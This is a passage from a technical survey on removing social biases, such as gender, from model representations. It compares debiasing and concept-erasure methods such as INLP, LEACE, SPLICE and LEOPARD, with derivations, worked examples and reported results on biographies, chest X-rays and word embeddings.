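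Scrubbing made gender hardest to extract, and its results did not get worse when the layer was refitted. But scrubbing had barely lowered the correlation, so refitting had little to restore. After refitting, the scrubbed and subsampled models had nearly equal correlations, 0.71 and 0.70, though the scrubbed model had the smaller sum of gaps. A probe could still predict gender from the scrubbed model's representations with 68.8% accuracy, compared with 90.7% without scrubbing, because biographies of women and men differ in more than pronouns. Among nurses, for example, "midwife" was associated with women and "emergency" with men. The paper's account suggests that this probe was run on scrubbed biographies. If so, part of the drop in accuracy comes from words missing from the input rather than from anything the network learned.

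Compression explained 5% of the variance in one bias measure, the sum of gaps, before the output layer was retrained and 45% afterwards. The share explained also rose for most of the other bias measures. The one clear exception was the gap in false positives, where it fell from 35% to 5%.

In a second task, coreference resolution, much more of the debiasing survived retraining. The task is to work out which person a pronoun refers to, and biased systems do better when the answer fits a stereotype, such as a male physician. Orgad and colleagues added a gender-swapped copy of each training example, which reduced the difference in F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences from 6.6 points to 2.3. Retraining the layers above a frozen RoBERTa on the original data raised the difference only to 3.7, compared with 6.1 for the model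 without debiasing. Debiasing had also lowered compression from 1.98 to 1.50. So retraining on biased data doesn't always restore a bias, and here the swapped examples seem to have changed the representation itself.

### Debiasing that makes the cue easier to read

Some repairs make a cue more readable. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, studied BERT, an older relative of RoBERTa, on MultiNLI, SNLI and FEVER. MultiNLI and SNLI ask whether one sentence follows from another, and FEVER asks whether evidence supports a claim. One shortcut in the sentence-pair datasets is word overlap. Models tend to answer "follows" when the first sentence contains all the words of the second, so they wrongly answer that "the singer thanked the judge" follows from "the judge thanked the singer".

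The debiasing methods all train a weak model to capture the shortcut, then focus the main model's training on examples the weak model gets wrong. Mendelson and Belinkov tested eight variants on MultiNLI. They measured accuracy on a challenge set of sentence pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and used MDL probing to measure how easily a linear probe could detect the shortcut cue, with higher compression meaning easier detection. For the cue where the second sentence is a continuous stretch of the first, ordinary fine-tuning gave 6.5% accuracy and a compression of 3.2, while the most successful variant gave 57.6% and 4.7. All eight variants raised both accuracy and compression, for this cue and for word overlap in general.

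Across seven combinations of cue and dataset, the correlation between better behaviour and higher compression was positive in six, ranging from 0.29 to 0.76. The exception was −0.26, for negation words on MultiNLI. Each correlation rests on only six to eight models, so the individual values are rough. On SNLI, two variants improved behaviour on overlapping pairs while lowering compression. The general trend also appeared within a single method when the researchers made it stronger. That method, debiased focal loss, minimises

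−(1/N) Σ (1 − p_b)^γ log p_m

where p_m and p_b are the probabilities that the main and weak models give to the correct label. A larger γ takes more weight away from examples that the weak model finds easy. As γ went from 1 to 4, the cue became steadily easier to extract.

A small calculation suggests one reason. Suppose there are two labels, 90% of overlapping pairs have the label "follows", and the weak model uses only the overlap, so it gives that label a probability of 0.9. With γ = 1, the pairs that follow carry a total weight of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the others 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so overlap no longer predicts the label. With γ = 2, the totals are 0.009 and 0.081. Now 90% of the weight is on pairs that do not follow, so overlap predicts the opposite label as strongly as it first predicted "follows". With γ = 4, that share rises to 99.9%. Training with these weights still favours a representation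 in which overlap is easy to read. Mendelson and Belinkov did not test this explanation, and it fits their other methods less directly.

A network may also need to detect the cue to handle it properly. Word order matters most when two sentences share all their words, so detecting overlap could help a network identify when to use word order. Similarly, Mendelson and Belinkov note that a probe that finds negative words may be picking up information that helps the model process the sentence. They also probed for nine general linguistic properties, such as tense and sentence length, and found little difference between debiased and ordinary models, so the increase was mostly specific to the shortcut cues.

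### Debiasing that makes the cue harder to read

Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *BLIND*, used almost the same loss and found the opposite trend. Their second model reads the main model's representation and, in one version, predicts the person's gender or race instead of the task's label. In the version called BLIND, it predicts whether the main model will answer correctly, so it needs no demographic labels. In both versions, the loss gives less weight to examples on which the second model is confident and right. The idea behind BLIND is that if the second model can predict success without knowing the task, the example was probably easy for a superficial reason.

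On the occupation task with BERT, BLIND lowered the correlation between gaps and the share of women from 0.81 to 0.69, and the version with a gender detector lowered it to 0.60. Accuracy fell by three to four points. In both versions, compression of gender and race tended to fall as γ rose, with some noise.

Orgad and Belinkov suggest that their result might differ from the 2021 result because they used demographics or success as stand-ins for the biased features, while Mendelson and Belinkov modelled those features explicitly. The way each method weights training examples makes this plausible. Weighting by a weak model that predicts the task's label reduces the influence of examples where cue and label agree, which can leave the cue associated with the opposite label. Weighting by a gender detector reduces the influence of any biography in which gender is obvious, whatever the occupation.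 Training then depends more on biographies with little gender information, so encoding gender helps the network less. The two projects also studied different tasks and kinds of bias, and nobody has separated the effects of these factors.

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, tried to change the representation directly. Their method, DCT, adds a second loss to the usual one. For example i with representation z_i, it is

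−(1/|P|) Σ_{j∈P} log [exp(z_i · z_j / τ) / Σ_k exp(z_i · z_k / τ)]

The set P contains examples with the same label as example i but very different shortcut cues, and τ is a constant. The sum over k includes an example with a different label but very similar cues. Minimising the loss moves z_i towards the examples in P and away from the one with a different label, so examples no longer end up close together just because they share a cue.

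On MultiNLI, DCT reduced the compression of word overlap from 3.29 to 2.79, while three reweighting and regularisation methods raised it to between 3.68 and 4.34. Accuracy on the overlap challenge set rose from 61.2% to 68.3%, and ordinary accuracy stayed at 84.2%. The same pattern held for the other cues and datasets. Lyu and colleagues argue that the other methods only adjust how the label depends on the biased features and leave the features in place. Even after DCT, probes detected the cues with 78% to 92% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.

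### The choice of data for the new layer

The result of retraining an output layer depends heavily on the training data, as recent work on image classifiers shows. In class unlearning, developers try to make a classifier forget one or more classes, then compare it with a network retrained from scratch without them. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) froze both kinds of network and trained new linear output layers on the full CIFAR-10 dataset of small photographs, including the forgotten class with its correct labels. Several unlearned networks that had scored zero on that class recognised it well again. But the network retrained without the class also reached 45.1% on it, so only recovery beyond that level suggests that an unlearned network had kept some information about the class.

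The reference can score surprisingly high. In *Forgotten but Recognizable*, Cai, Kim and Joo (2026) found that linear probes also recognise forgotten classes in retrained networks, and do so better in more accurate networks. Features learned from the other classes are good enough to pick out the missing one. Similarly, in the Dominoes experiments, features learned for telling 0 from 1 were good enough to tell coats from dresses.

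The opposite mistake is to leave out the relevant examples. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) trained new layers only on the classes that the networks were supposed to keep. Nearly all the unlearning methods then looked the same as retraining from scratch on the forgotten images, because the new layer had no examples of the missing class. Differences appeared when the researchers retaught the networks part of the forgotten material or adapted them to new tasks. The method that looked closest to retraining by the standard accuracy measures had the largest mismatch in its features for the forgotten images.

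Part of the apparent forgetting may come from the constants b_k that the output layer adds to each class's score. According to *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning* (2026), further training on only the remaining classes lowers these constants for the forgotten classes. The same happens in a network retrained from scratch, so a low constant doesn't show that the repair is fake. But a low constant can stop the network from predicting a class without changing the representation, and a new output layer does not inherit it.

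### When later fine-tuning changes the whole model

People who adapt a language model often update the earlier layers as well as the last one, so a bias has more ways to return. Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, applied three debiasing methods to seven language models and found that the models relearned social biases during fine-tuning on new tasks. They traced this to unfair associations in the new training texts and to biased labels.

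Results from 2025 and 2026 vary with the model and the method. *GRADIEND* (2025) reports that fine-tuning GPT-2 to resolve pronouns removed the effect of earlier debiasing. DistilBERT kept the effect, and in most of the other models this fine-tuning reduced bias even without debiasing. Debiasing after fine-tuning avoided the loss but sometimes reduced accuracy slightly. *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) tested an edit to the image generator Stable Diffusion meant to balance the genders in pictures of six professions, including chief executives and housekeepers. All four later fine-tuning methods weakened the edit for every profession.

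Harmless training data can also have this effect. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) found that fine-tuning a small part of a chat model's weights on benign data can make it less fair, and that Gemma-7B was much more vulnerable than Llama-3-8B under the same settings. Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) report in *RobustDebias* that ordinary fine-tuning by ERM often amplifies social biases in BERT models. They address this by changing the later fine-tuning, using a method from the same family as group DRO.

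*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) makes the more optimistic claim that models fine-tuned from an unbiased base will stay essentially unbiased. Its evidence is that weight changes computed to debias a base model also work when added to an instruction-tuned version. That experiment debiases the model after fine-tuning, so it does not test whether debiasing survives fine-tuning. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2021) offers better support because it debiased models first and then fine-tuned them on new tasks. A review, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), cites this study as evidence that debiasing beforehand reduces the bias passed on to the fine-tuned model.

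### Frozen models and models that others adapt

If a company deploys the subsampled occupation classifier and never changes its weights, the correlation stays at 0.32 on biographies like those in the test. The 0.70 comes from a classifier with a different last layer. Neither refitting nor compression measures how much the frozen model's answers depend on gender in the cases it will be used on, which is what matters here.

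Frozen weights give less assurance for a general language model, because users can give it new tasks through prompts alone. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found correlations of at least 0.94 between models' gender bias before and after prompting on a pronoun task. *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias* (2026) reported that fine-tuning against gender bias reduced it in a model's answers, but that adversarial prompts could reactivate associations still present in the model's representations.

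Retraining the output layer is a quick way to test what may happen when others adapt a model. If a new linear layer trained on the original data restores the bias, a user who trains on similar data should expect the same. If it does not, full fine-tuning might still rebuild the cue from the input. The user's data matter as much as the model does. On the same pretrained RoBERTa, a new layer gave a correlation of 0.84 or 0.16, depending on whether its training set was balanced. Someone who reuses the subsampled model for another task keeps its readable gender information but not its balanced output layer, so they must also balance the new data.

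## What does concept erasure guarantee?

Last-layer retraining leaves a cue in the representation, so a new output layer can learn to use it again. Concept erasure tries to prevent this by placing a fixed function r between the frozen network and the output layer, so that every output layer, old or new, receives r(x) instead of the representation x. If r has removed gender, a new layer trained on imbalanced biographies should have no gender signal to learn from. How well this works depends on how removal is defined, and the best-known methods define it precisely but narrowly.

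### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier with weights w to predict the concept from the representation.
2. Subtract from every representation its component along w, so that x becomes x − (w · x / w · w) w. The classifier now gives every input the same score.
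3. Train another classifier on the result, and stop when it does no better than guessing the most common value.

A linear classifier could at first separate the vectors of male-leaning and female-leaning words with 100% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 49.3% after 35 rounds of erasure. Removing ten directions learned from data lowered accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "he" and "she", lowered it only to 80.7%.

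Ravfogel and colleagues also placed the projection between a frozen BERT and a refitted last layer that predicts occupations from biographies. After 300 rounds, accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. The gap between the shares of men and women classified correctly, measured as a root mean square over occupations, fell from 0.184 to 0.095.

INLP can remove useful information along with the concept. Suppose the representation is (s + n, n), where the sign of s is the concept and n is unrelated, useful information. The best linear predictor of s is the first entry minus the second, so the first round removes the direction (1, −1). This leaves only the sum of the entries, s + 2n, which still correlates with s. A second round removes the sum too, which erases both s and n. If the representation were (s, n), one round would remove s and keep n.

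The two representations contain exactly the same information. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses this construction to prove that the number of erasure rounds depends on the choice of coordinates. This number therefore does not measure how many dimensions a concept occupies.

INLP can remove many more dimensions than necessary. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, used it to remove parts of speech from BERT's representations. Twenty rounds removed 360 dimensions and still left some of the concept readable, while their own method needed to remove only 17. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, used a single projection to remove the difference between the two groups' mean vectors. This erased gender about as well as 35 rounds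 of INLP and disturbed the other relations between words less.

### Linear guardedness

The group means determine whether a representation linearly guards a concept. A representation does so if, for any convex loss, no linear predictor of the concept achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. Belrose and colleagues proved that this holds exactly when every entry of the representation has zero covariance with the concept.

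For a concept z that is 1 in a share p of cases and 0 otherwise, the covariance with entry x_i is

Cov(x_i, z) = p(1 − p) (E[x_i | z = 1] − E[x_i | z = 0])

so zero covariance means that the two groups have the same mean vector.

If the two groups have equal means, a linear predictor has the same average score, m, in both, because its average score in a group is its score at the group's mean. With a convex loss, the predictor's average loss in each group is then at least as high as the loss from always guessing m (Jensen's inequality).

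For the other direction, suppose the covariance is not zero. Start from the best constant guess under logistic loss, which gives every input the probability p. The slope of the expected loss with respect to the weights is

E[(p − z) x] = −Cov(x, z)

so a small step of the weights along the covariance lowers the loss. Some linear predictor then beats the constant, and the representation does not guard the concept.

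A linear rule can still predict the group accurately from a feature that meets this definition, because the definition concerns loss, not accuracy. Suppose a single feature equals 1 for 90% of group A and −9 for the rest, and equals −1 for 90% of group B and 9 for the rest. Both means are zero, so the feature linearly guards the group, and logistic regression will learn nothing from it. Yet the rule "A if the feature is positive" is right 90% of the time. Similarly, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear score can still rank one group above the other when their means are equal.

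### The LEACE formula

An affine map r(x) = Px + b changes the covariance with the concept from Σ_xz to PΣ_xz. It therefore guards the concept exactly when P sends every column of Σ_xz to zero. Many maps do this, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that moves the representations the least, in mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺ Q W (x − μ)

- μ is the mean representation.
- W is the whitening matrix, the inverse square root of the representation's covariance Σ_xx.
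- Q is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of WΣ_xz, the whitened directions that covary with the concept.
- W⁺ undoes the whitening.

The map centres and whitens x, picks out the part that covaries with the concept, converts that part back to the original coordinates and subtracts it. For a binary concept, write c for Σ_xz. If Σ_xx is invertible, the formula becomes

r(x) = x − c · [cᵀ Σ_xx⁻¹ (x − μ)] / [cᵀ Σ_xx⁻¹ c]

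The numerator is the best least-squares prediction of the concept from x, up to scale and an added constant. LEACE subtracts c in proportion to the numerator. When s and n are independent and have equal variance, LEACE maps (s + n, n) to (n, n), which removes s and keeps n. The calculation needs only means and covariances, so there are no classifiers to train. *MidSteer* (2026) uses the same zero-covariance condition to steer generative models.

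### SPLICE and a two-dimensional example

LEACE keeps the representation close to the original without considering what anyone will use it for. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second condition. Their method, SPLICE, requires PΣ_xz = 0 and also PΣ_xy = Σ_xy, where y is the task label. Among the maps that meet both conditions, it chooses the one that moves the representations least:

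P = W⁺ V (Uᵀ V)⁻¹ Uᵀ W

The columns of U span the whitened directions that do not covary with the concept. The columns of V span the whitened task covariance and every direction unrelated to both the task and the concept. No solution exists if the task covariance and the concept covariance point in the same direction.

Take a representation (x1, x2) with mean zero and identity covariance, so whitening changes nothing. Let its covariance with the concept be (0.6, 0) and with the task (0.5, 0.5). LEACE has to send (1, 0) to zero and leaves the other direction alone:

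(x1, x2) → (0, x2)

The task covariance becomes (0, 0.5). SPLICE must also send (0.5, 0.5) to itself. Since (1, 0) goes to zero, (0, 1) has to go to (1, 1), which gives

(x1, x2) → (x2, x2)

Both results have zero covariance with the concept, because x2 never covaried with it. Only SPLICE keeps the task covariance at (0.5, 0.5), but it moves the vectors further, by a mean squared distance of 2 instead of 1. It adds no information, since its output is x2 written twice.

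### Why refitting cancels the difference

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters prove that if someone refits the last layer without regularisation, all projections that erase the same subspace lead to the same predictions, because they all leave the same set of scores to choose from.

A layer with weights v on top of a projection P computes v · Px. This is a linear score of the original x, and it ignores the erased subspace because P sends that subspace to zero. Conversely, if a linear score u · x ignores the erased subspace, a layer with weights u reproduces it, because x − Px lies in that subspace and so u · Px = u · x. The layer can therefore compute all the linear scores that ignore the erased subspace, and no others, whichever projection the developer chose. If one of these scores uniquely minimizes the loss, refitting finds the same score for every such projection.

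In the example, a layer on top of LEACE computes v2·x2, and a layer on top of SPLICE computes (v1 + v2)·x2. Both layers can produce any multiple of x2. Least squares gives 0.5·x2 in both cases.

The proof also shows that, for a single linear classifier, erasing and then refitting is the same as retraining the last layer on the original representation while forbidding it to use certain directions. The two methods differ when other people fit their own layers, because erasure builds the restriction into the vectors they receive.

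The choice of projection does matter if the refit penalizes the weights. If we add the sum of squared weights to the expected squared error in the example, the best score is 0.25·x2 after LEACE and about 0.33·x2 after SPLICE, because splitting a weight between two copies of x2 reduces the penalty. Only the size of the score changes here, but when features are correlated, a penalty can also change their relative weights and therefore the answers.

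The choice also matters if nobody refits the layer. Suppose the old score is 2x1 − x2, whose covariance with the task is 0.5. LEACE turns it into −x2, whose covariance is −0.5, the wrong sign, while SPLICE turns it into x2 and keeps the covariance at 0.5. SPLICE preserves the covariance with the task for every fixed linear score.

SPLICE can still predict the task label less accurately than LEACE. The least-squares layer for the original representation computes 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2. LEACE turns this into 0.5·x2, the best remaining score, and SPLICE turns it into x2. If the task label has variance one, the mean squared error is 0.75 after LEACE and 1 after SPLICE, which is no better than a constant guess. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters acknowledge that they have no theory of when preserving the task covariance helps.

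### Results on biographies

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters fine-tuned BERT on all 28 professions in the Bias in Bios biographies and erased gender from its last-layer representation. They compared SPLICE with LEACE and with spectral attribute removal (SAL), which removes the same subspace by an orthogonal projection, without whitening. Gaps between men and women are in percentage points.

| | Accuracy, old layer | Gap, old layer | Accuracy, refitted | Gap, refitted |
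|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 81.3% | 14.2 | 81.6% | 14.2 |
| SAL | 78.4% | 13.3 | 81.5% | 12.9 |
| LEACE | 81.1% | 12.1 | 81.6% | 13.1 |
| SPLICE | 81.1% | 12.4 | 81.6% | 13.3 |

With the old layer, SAL lost about three points of accuracy and the other two methods lost almost nothing. After refitting, the three were statistically indistinguishable, even though the refit included a penalty. None of them narrowed the gap much.

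The methods differed more when gender strongly predicted the task label. In a second experiment, the task was to distinguish professors from non-professors, and the researchers varied the share of training biographies that described male professors or female non-professors. In the test set, gender and profession were unrelated. As the share rose from 50% to 90%, SPLICE became more accurate than LEACE and SAL, both on average and in the worst group. At 90%, LEACE kept 7% of the task covariance, measured by squared length, and SAL kept 0.1%. When the researchers reduced the penalty to 0.0001, the difference in accuracy disappeared, as the theorem predicts.

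Refitting the last layer of a large language model is often impractical, so the choice of projection matters more for these models. The same paper tests whether Llama 2 7B continues phrases such as "the plumber wanted that" with "he" or "she". A one-unit increase in a profession's male-stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.59 before erasure, 0.85 after LEACE and 0.79 after SPLICE. A one-unit increase in the factual gender score, which separates "waiter" from "waitress", multiplied the odds by 15.7 before erasure, 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3 after SPLICE. SPLICE therefore strengthened the model's use of factual gender, much as it doubled the score in the example.

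### The cost when concept and task are correlated

Removing a concept that helps to predict the task usually lowers accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues measured this on tweets, where the task was to tell happy from sad and the concept was the writer's dialect, African American or Standard American English. When each dialect made up half of the happy tweets, removing dialect with INLP lowered accuracy from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the happy tweets were in African American English, it lowered accuracy from 84% to 67%, and the gap between the dialects fell from 0.45 to 0.15. Some of the lost accuracy had presumably come from using dialect to predict sentiment.

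He and colleagues work out where erasure does harm. They used 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The task was to detect a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the concept was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat one. About 88% of the images with a tube show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without.

Suppose a linear score is higher by d, on average, for images with a pneumothorax, whether or not there is a tube. Let m1 and m0 be the average scores of images without a pneumothorax, with and without a tube. The average over all tube images is m1 + 0.88d, and over all others m0 + 0.11d. Linear guardedness makes these averages equal, so

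m1 − m0 = −0.77d

Every informative score of this kind must subtract 0.77d from images with a tube. A treated pneumothorax therefore scores only 0.23d above a healthy lung without a tube, compared with d for an untreated one.

The experimental results were consistent with this. He and colleagues measured AUROC, the probability that a random positive image scores higher than a random negative one. LEACE lowered the AUROC of a refitted linear classifier from 0.907 to 0.731, and treated pneumothoraces became harder to detect than untreated ones. With SPLICE (which later papers call SPLINCE), the AUROC of refitted linear classifiers was within 0.009 of the LEACE result, so preserving the task covariance did not prevent the drop.

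The researchers also tried a variant of LEACE that equalises the means only among images with the same diagnosis. Its AUROC was 0.865. The variant leaves the tube predictable from the diagnosis, so it does not guard the tube over the whole population. He and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable when a binary task and a binary concept are associated. A representation that guards the concept over the whole population and keeps any linear signal for the task must leave linear information about the concept within at least one task class.

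Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase gender from a frozen BERT's representation of the biographies. With the old occupation classifier, accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gender gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier raised accuracy to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158, reversing about two thirds of the reduction. The gap may have returned because LEACE made the mean vectors of men and women equal overall, but not necessarily among nurses or among surgeons. Ravfogel and colleagues had anticipated this problem in 2020. In their biography experiments, they trained each INLP classifier on people from a single occupation to remove gender within occupations too.

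A stricter goal than linear guardedness would require erasing even more information about other concepts. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a language model that uses only the verb forms "walk", always plural, and "goes", always singular. Erasing the direction for grammatical number leaves information about which verb is used, and the verb reveals the number. Removing all information about number would therefore require erasing the verb's identity too.

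### Where the guarantee applies

The theorem covers linear predictors, but nonlinear ones may still detect the concept. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) surveys earlier nonlinear erasure methods and notes that they offered only limited guarantees.

The guarantee also holds only for the distribution on which the developer estimated the means and covariances. On the data used to fit LEACE, a fully trained logistic probe for the concept has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 by construction, so that result is not evidence about other data. In experiments by He and colleagues, linear probes reached 0.538 to 0.554 on new photographs of faces. These errors shrink as the fitting sample grows, but a change in the population can cause larger ones. In the two-dimensional example, x2 had no covariance with the concept. If x2 does covary with the concept in data from a new hospital or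 a new decade, LEACE leaves that signal unchanged and SPLICE's output contains two copies of it.

Finally, erasure doesn't change the weights before the layer where the developer applies it, so the earlier layers still compute the concept for every input. Anyone who has the whole model can delete the erasure map and recover the original representation. Someone who has only the erased vectors cannot, so erasure offers more protection when developers share the vectors than when they share the whole model.

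When the map sits in the middle of a network, later nonlinear layers may also make the concept linearly readable again. Belrose and colleagues therefore propose "concept scrubbing", which applies LEACE at every layer. They fit the maps in order from the first layer to the last, because each edit changes what later layers receive. Scrubbing parts of speech from LLaMA 7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. The model evidently depended on part-of-speech information. They note that it is still unknown whether a network trained with such maps in place would learn to encode the concept nonlinearly instead.

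## How much of an erased concept can still be recovered?

LEACE prevents only linear predictors from recovering the erased concept, so nonlinear ones may still recover it. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed a similar problem earlier with word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words.

"Lipstick on a Pig" (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) examines two methods for removing gender bias from word embeddings. Both methods measure a word's bias by its component along the direction from "she" to "he". Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) set this component to zero for every word that is not gendered by definition. Zhao and colleagues (2018) trained new embeddings that concentrate gender in the last entry, which users can then drop. Both methods greatly reduced bias by this measure.

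Gonen and Goldberg excluded explicitly gendered words like "mother" and took the 1,000 remaining words with the strongest original bias, half male-biased and half female-biased. They clustered these words into two groups without using gender labels. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and tested it on the other 4,000.

| | 2016 method, before | 2016 method, after | 2018 method, ordinary embeddings | 2018 method, debiased |
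|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

Removing one direction hardly changes the distances between most words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". After the 2016 method, the number of male-biased words near a profession still correlated with the profession's original bias at 0.61, down from 0.75. Gonen and Goldberg concluded that such methods were "mostly hiding the bias, not removing it". A program that sorts CVs could learn to favour a few male-stereotyped words and then also favour others near them.

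These tests used the most biased words, so the accuracies would probably be lower for typical vocabulary. The clustering algorithm, k-means, separates two clusters with a flat boundary, so a linear rule was enough to recover most of the gender labels. INLP, which Gonen and Goldberg helped develop the following year, searches for linear signals of this kind.

### Four points on a line

Linear erasure can miss information that a nonlinear predictor can recover. Suppose a representation is a single number, x, which is −1 or 1 for class 0 and −2 or 2 for class 1, with all four values equally likely. Both classes have mean zero, so x has no covariance with the class. No linear predictor can beat a constant guess in convex loss, and LEACE would leave x unchanged. But the absolute value of x identifies the class every time, because it is 1 for class 0 and 2 for class 1.

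Linear guardedness sets a minimum for a linear classifier's loss but doesn't limit its accuracy, so the classifier can still do better than chance here. The rule "class 1 if x is above 1.5" is right for three of the four points and wrong only at −2. If the classifier's score is 2(x − 1.5), its logistic loss is 0.01 at −1, 0.31 at both 1 and 2, and 7.0 at −2. The average is 1.91, while predicting 50% for every point gives 0.69. A smaller slope reduces the loss at −2, but no slope brings the average below 0.69.

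A linear model with three classes can reveal the concept completely. Let its scores be

- left: −x − 1.5
- middle: 0
- right: x − 1.5

The model picks the class with the highest score, so its boundaries are at −1.5 and 1.5. It answers "left" for −2, "middle" for −1 and 1, and "right" for 2, so anyone who sees the answer knows the original class. Each score is a linear function of x, but picking the highest of the three is nonlinear. The concept can leak this way without anyone intending it. For example, if x is the day's temperature relative to the average, the three answers could be "cold", "mild" and "hot", and the erased concept could be extreme weather.

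### What a later classifier can reveal

In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) studied this problem in general, asking whether someone could still infer a concept from the answers of a classifier trained for another task on a log-linearly guarded representation. A representation is log-linearly guarded if no log-linear model (logistic regression or its multiclass version, softmax regression) predicts the concept from it with a lower log loss than the base rates give.

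When the concept and the task both have two classes, a linear classifier's yes-or-no answers provably cannot leak the concept, provided that the representation is guarded against "discretised" predictors. These predictors can output only two probabilities, δ on one side of a linear boundary and 1 − δ on the other. If the classifier's answers did help to predict the concept, a discretised predictor could use the same boundary to predict the concept directly from the representation, which the guarding rules out.

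The four points do not meet that condition. A discretised predictor with its boundary at 1.5 and δ = 0.75 classifies three of the four correctly, so its average log loss is 0.56, lower than 0.69. Ordinary logistic regression cannot do this because its loss at −2 grows with the distance from the boundary. A binary classifier with its boundary at 1.5 therefore leaks the concept, since it outputs "above" only for class 1. LEACE protects against ordinary log-linear models, so the theorem does not automatically apply to its output.

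Ravfogel and colleagues also prove a bound based on accuracy. Suppose the two concept groups are equally common and no linear classifier can identify the group with accuracy above 50% + ε. If a binary classifier outputs "yes" for a share d more of one group than of the other, then guessing the group from its output has accuracy 50% + d/2, so d can be at most 2ε. (The paper adds the differences for "yes" and "no" and states the bound as 4ε.) In the example, ε is 0.25 and the classifier reaches the limit, because it outputs "above" for half of class 1 and none of class 0. The bound holds even if the groups are unevenly distributed within the task's classes.

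This protection does not extend to models with more than two classes. If linear boundaries can divide the representation space into regions that each contain only one value of the concept, then the predictions of some multiclass linear model reveal the concept almost perfectly. The researchers tested this on BERT representations of biographies after applying R-LACE, an erasure method that trains a projection against a linear predictor of gender. Models with only four to eight labels could reveal almost all the gender information. But the researchers had trained these models to reveal gender, using labels that were not occupations, so the result does not measure how much an ordinary occupation classifier would leak. With two classes, ordinary occupation classifiers leaked much less than classifiers trained to reveal gender.

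### Kernelised erasure

One way to handle nonlinear signals is to add features and then erase linearly. In the example, a linear predictor that receives both x and x² can identify the class, because x² is 1 for class 0 and 4 for class 1. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, generalised this idea with kernels. A kernel measures the similarity of two inputs as the dot product of two much longer lists of features, without writing the lists out. The method trains a predictor to find the concept in this feature space while a projection removes the direction that would help the predictor most.

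The erased features then have to be converted back into an ordinary representation, which is difficult because there may be no representation with exactly those features. In the example, removing the class information from (x, x²) turns (1, 1) into (1, 2.5), but no x produces (1, 2.5), since the square of 1 is 1. The researchers therefore trained another network to find a vector whose features are as close as possible to the erased ones.

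One study tested seven kernels and combinations of kernels for erasing gender from word embeddings labelled as male-biased or female-biased. Before erasure, every kernel predicted gender with over 99% accuracy. When the predictor used the same kernel and settings as the eraser, accuracy fell to between 49% and 75% on average, depending on the kernel. But erasure did not protect against most other predictors. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, a polynomial predictor with different settings still reached 98%. A small neural network with one hidden layer reached 97% whichever kernel the eraser used.

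The erasure did little damage. The correlation between the embeddings' word similarities and human ratings fell only from 0.400 to between 0.387 and 0.396. In a separate test on BERT biographies, occupation accuracy fell from 76.9% to 74.2%. These small losses are less impressive given that a small network can still recover nearly all the gender labels. One common bias measure, which compares how closely male and female names lie to words for science and art, fell by about half with every kernel, including the linear one. That measure alone would not have shown that the labels were still recoverable.

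### LEOPARD

A kernel can also compare the two groups' whole distributions instead of only their means. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, did this in their method, LEOPARD. It learns an orthogonal projection that minimises the maximum mean discrepancy between the projected groups:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are independent draws from one group, y and y′ from the other, and k is a Gaussian kernel, which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are the same. For the four points, with a kernel width of 1, MMD² is 0.45 even though the means are equal.

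In LEOPARD, the user chooses how many dimensions to keep. The better version applies a form of LEACE first, because the kernel objective was poor at removing strong linear signals. Saillenfest and Lemberger tested it on 768-dimensional BERT representations of biographies, using neural networks as probes.

| | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
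| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Most common answer | 53.5% | 33.5% |

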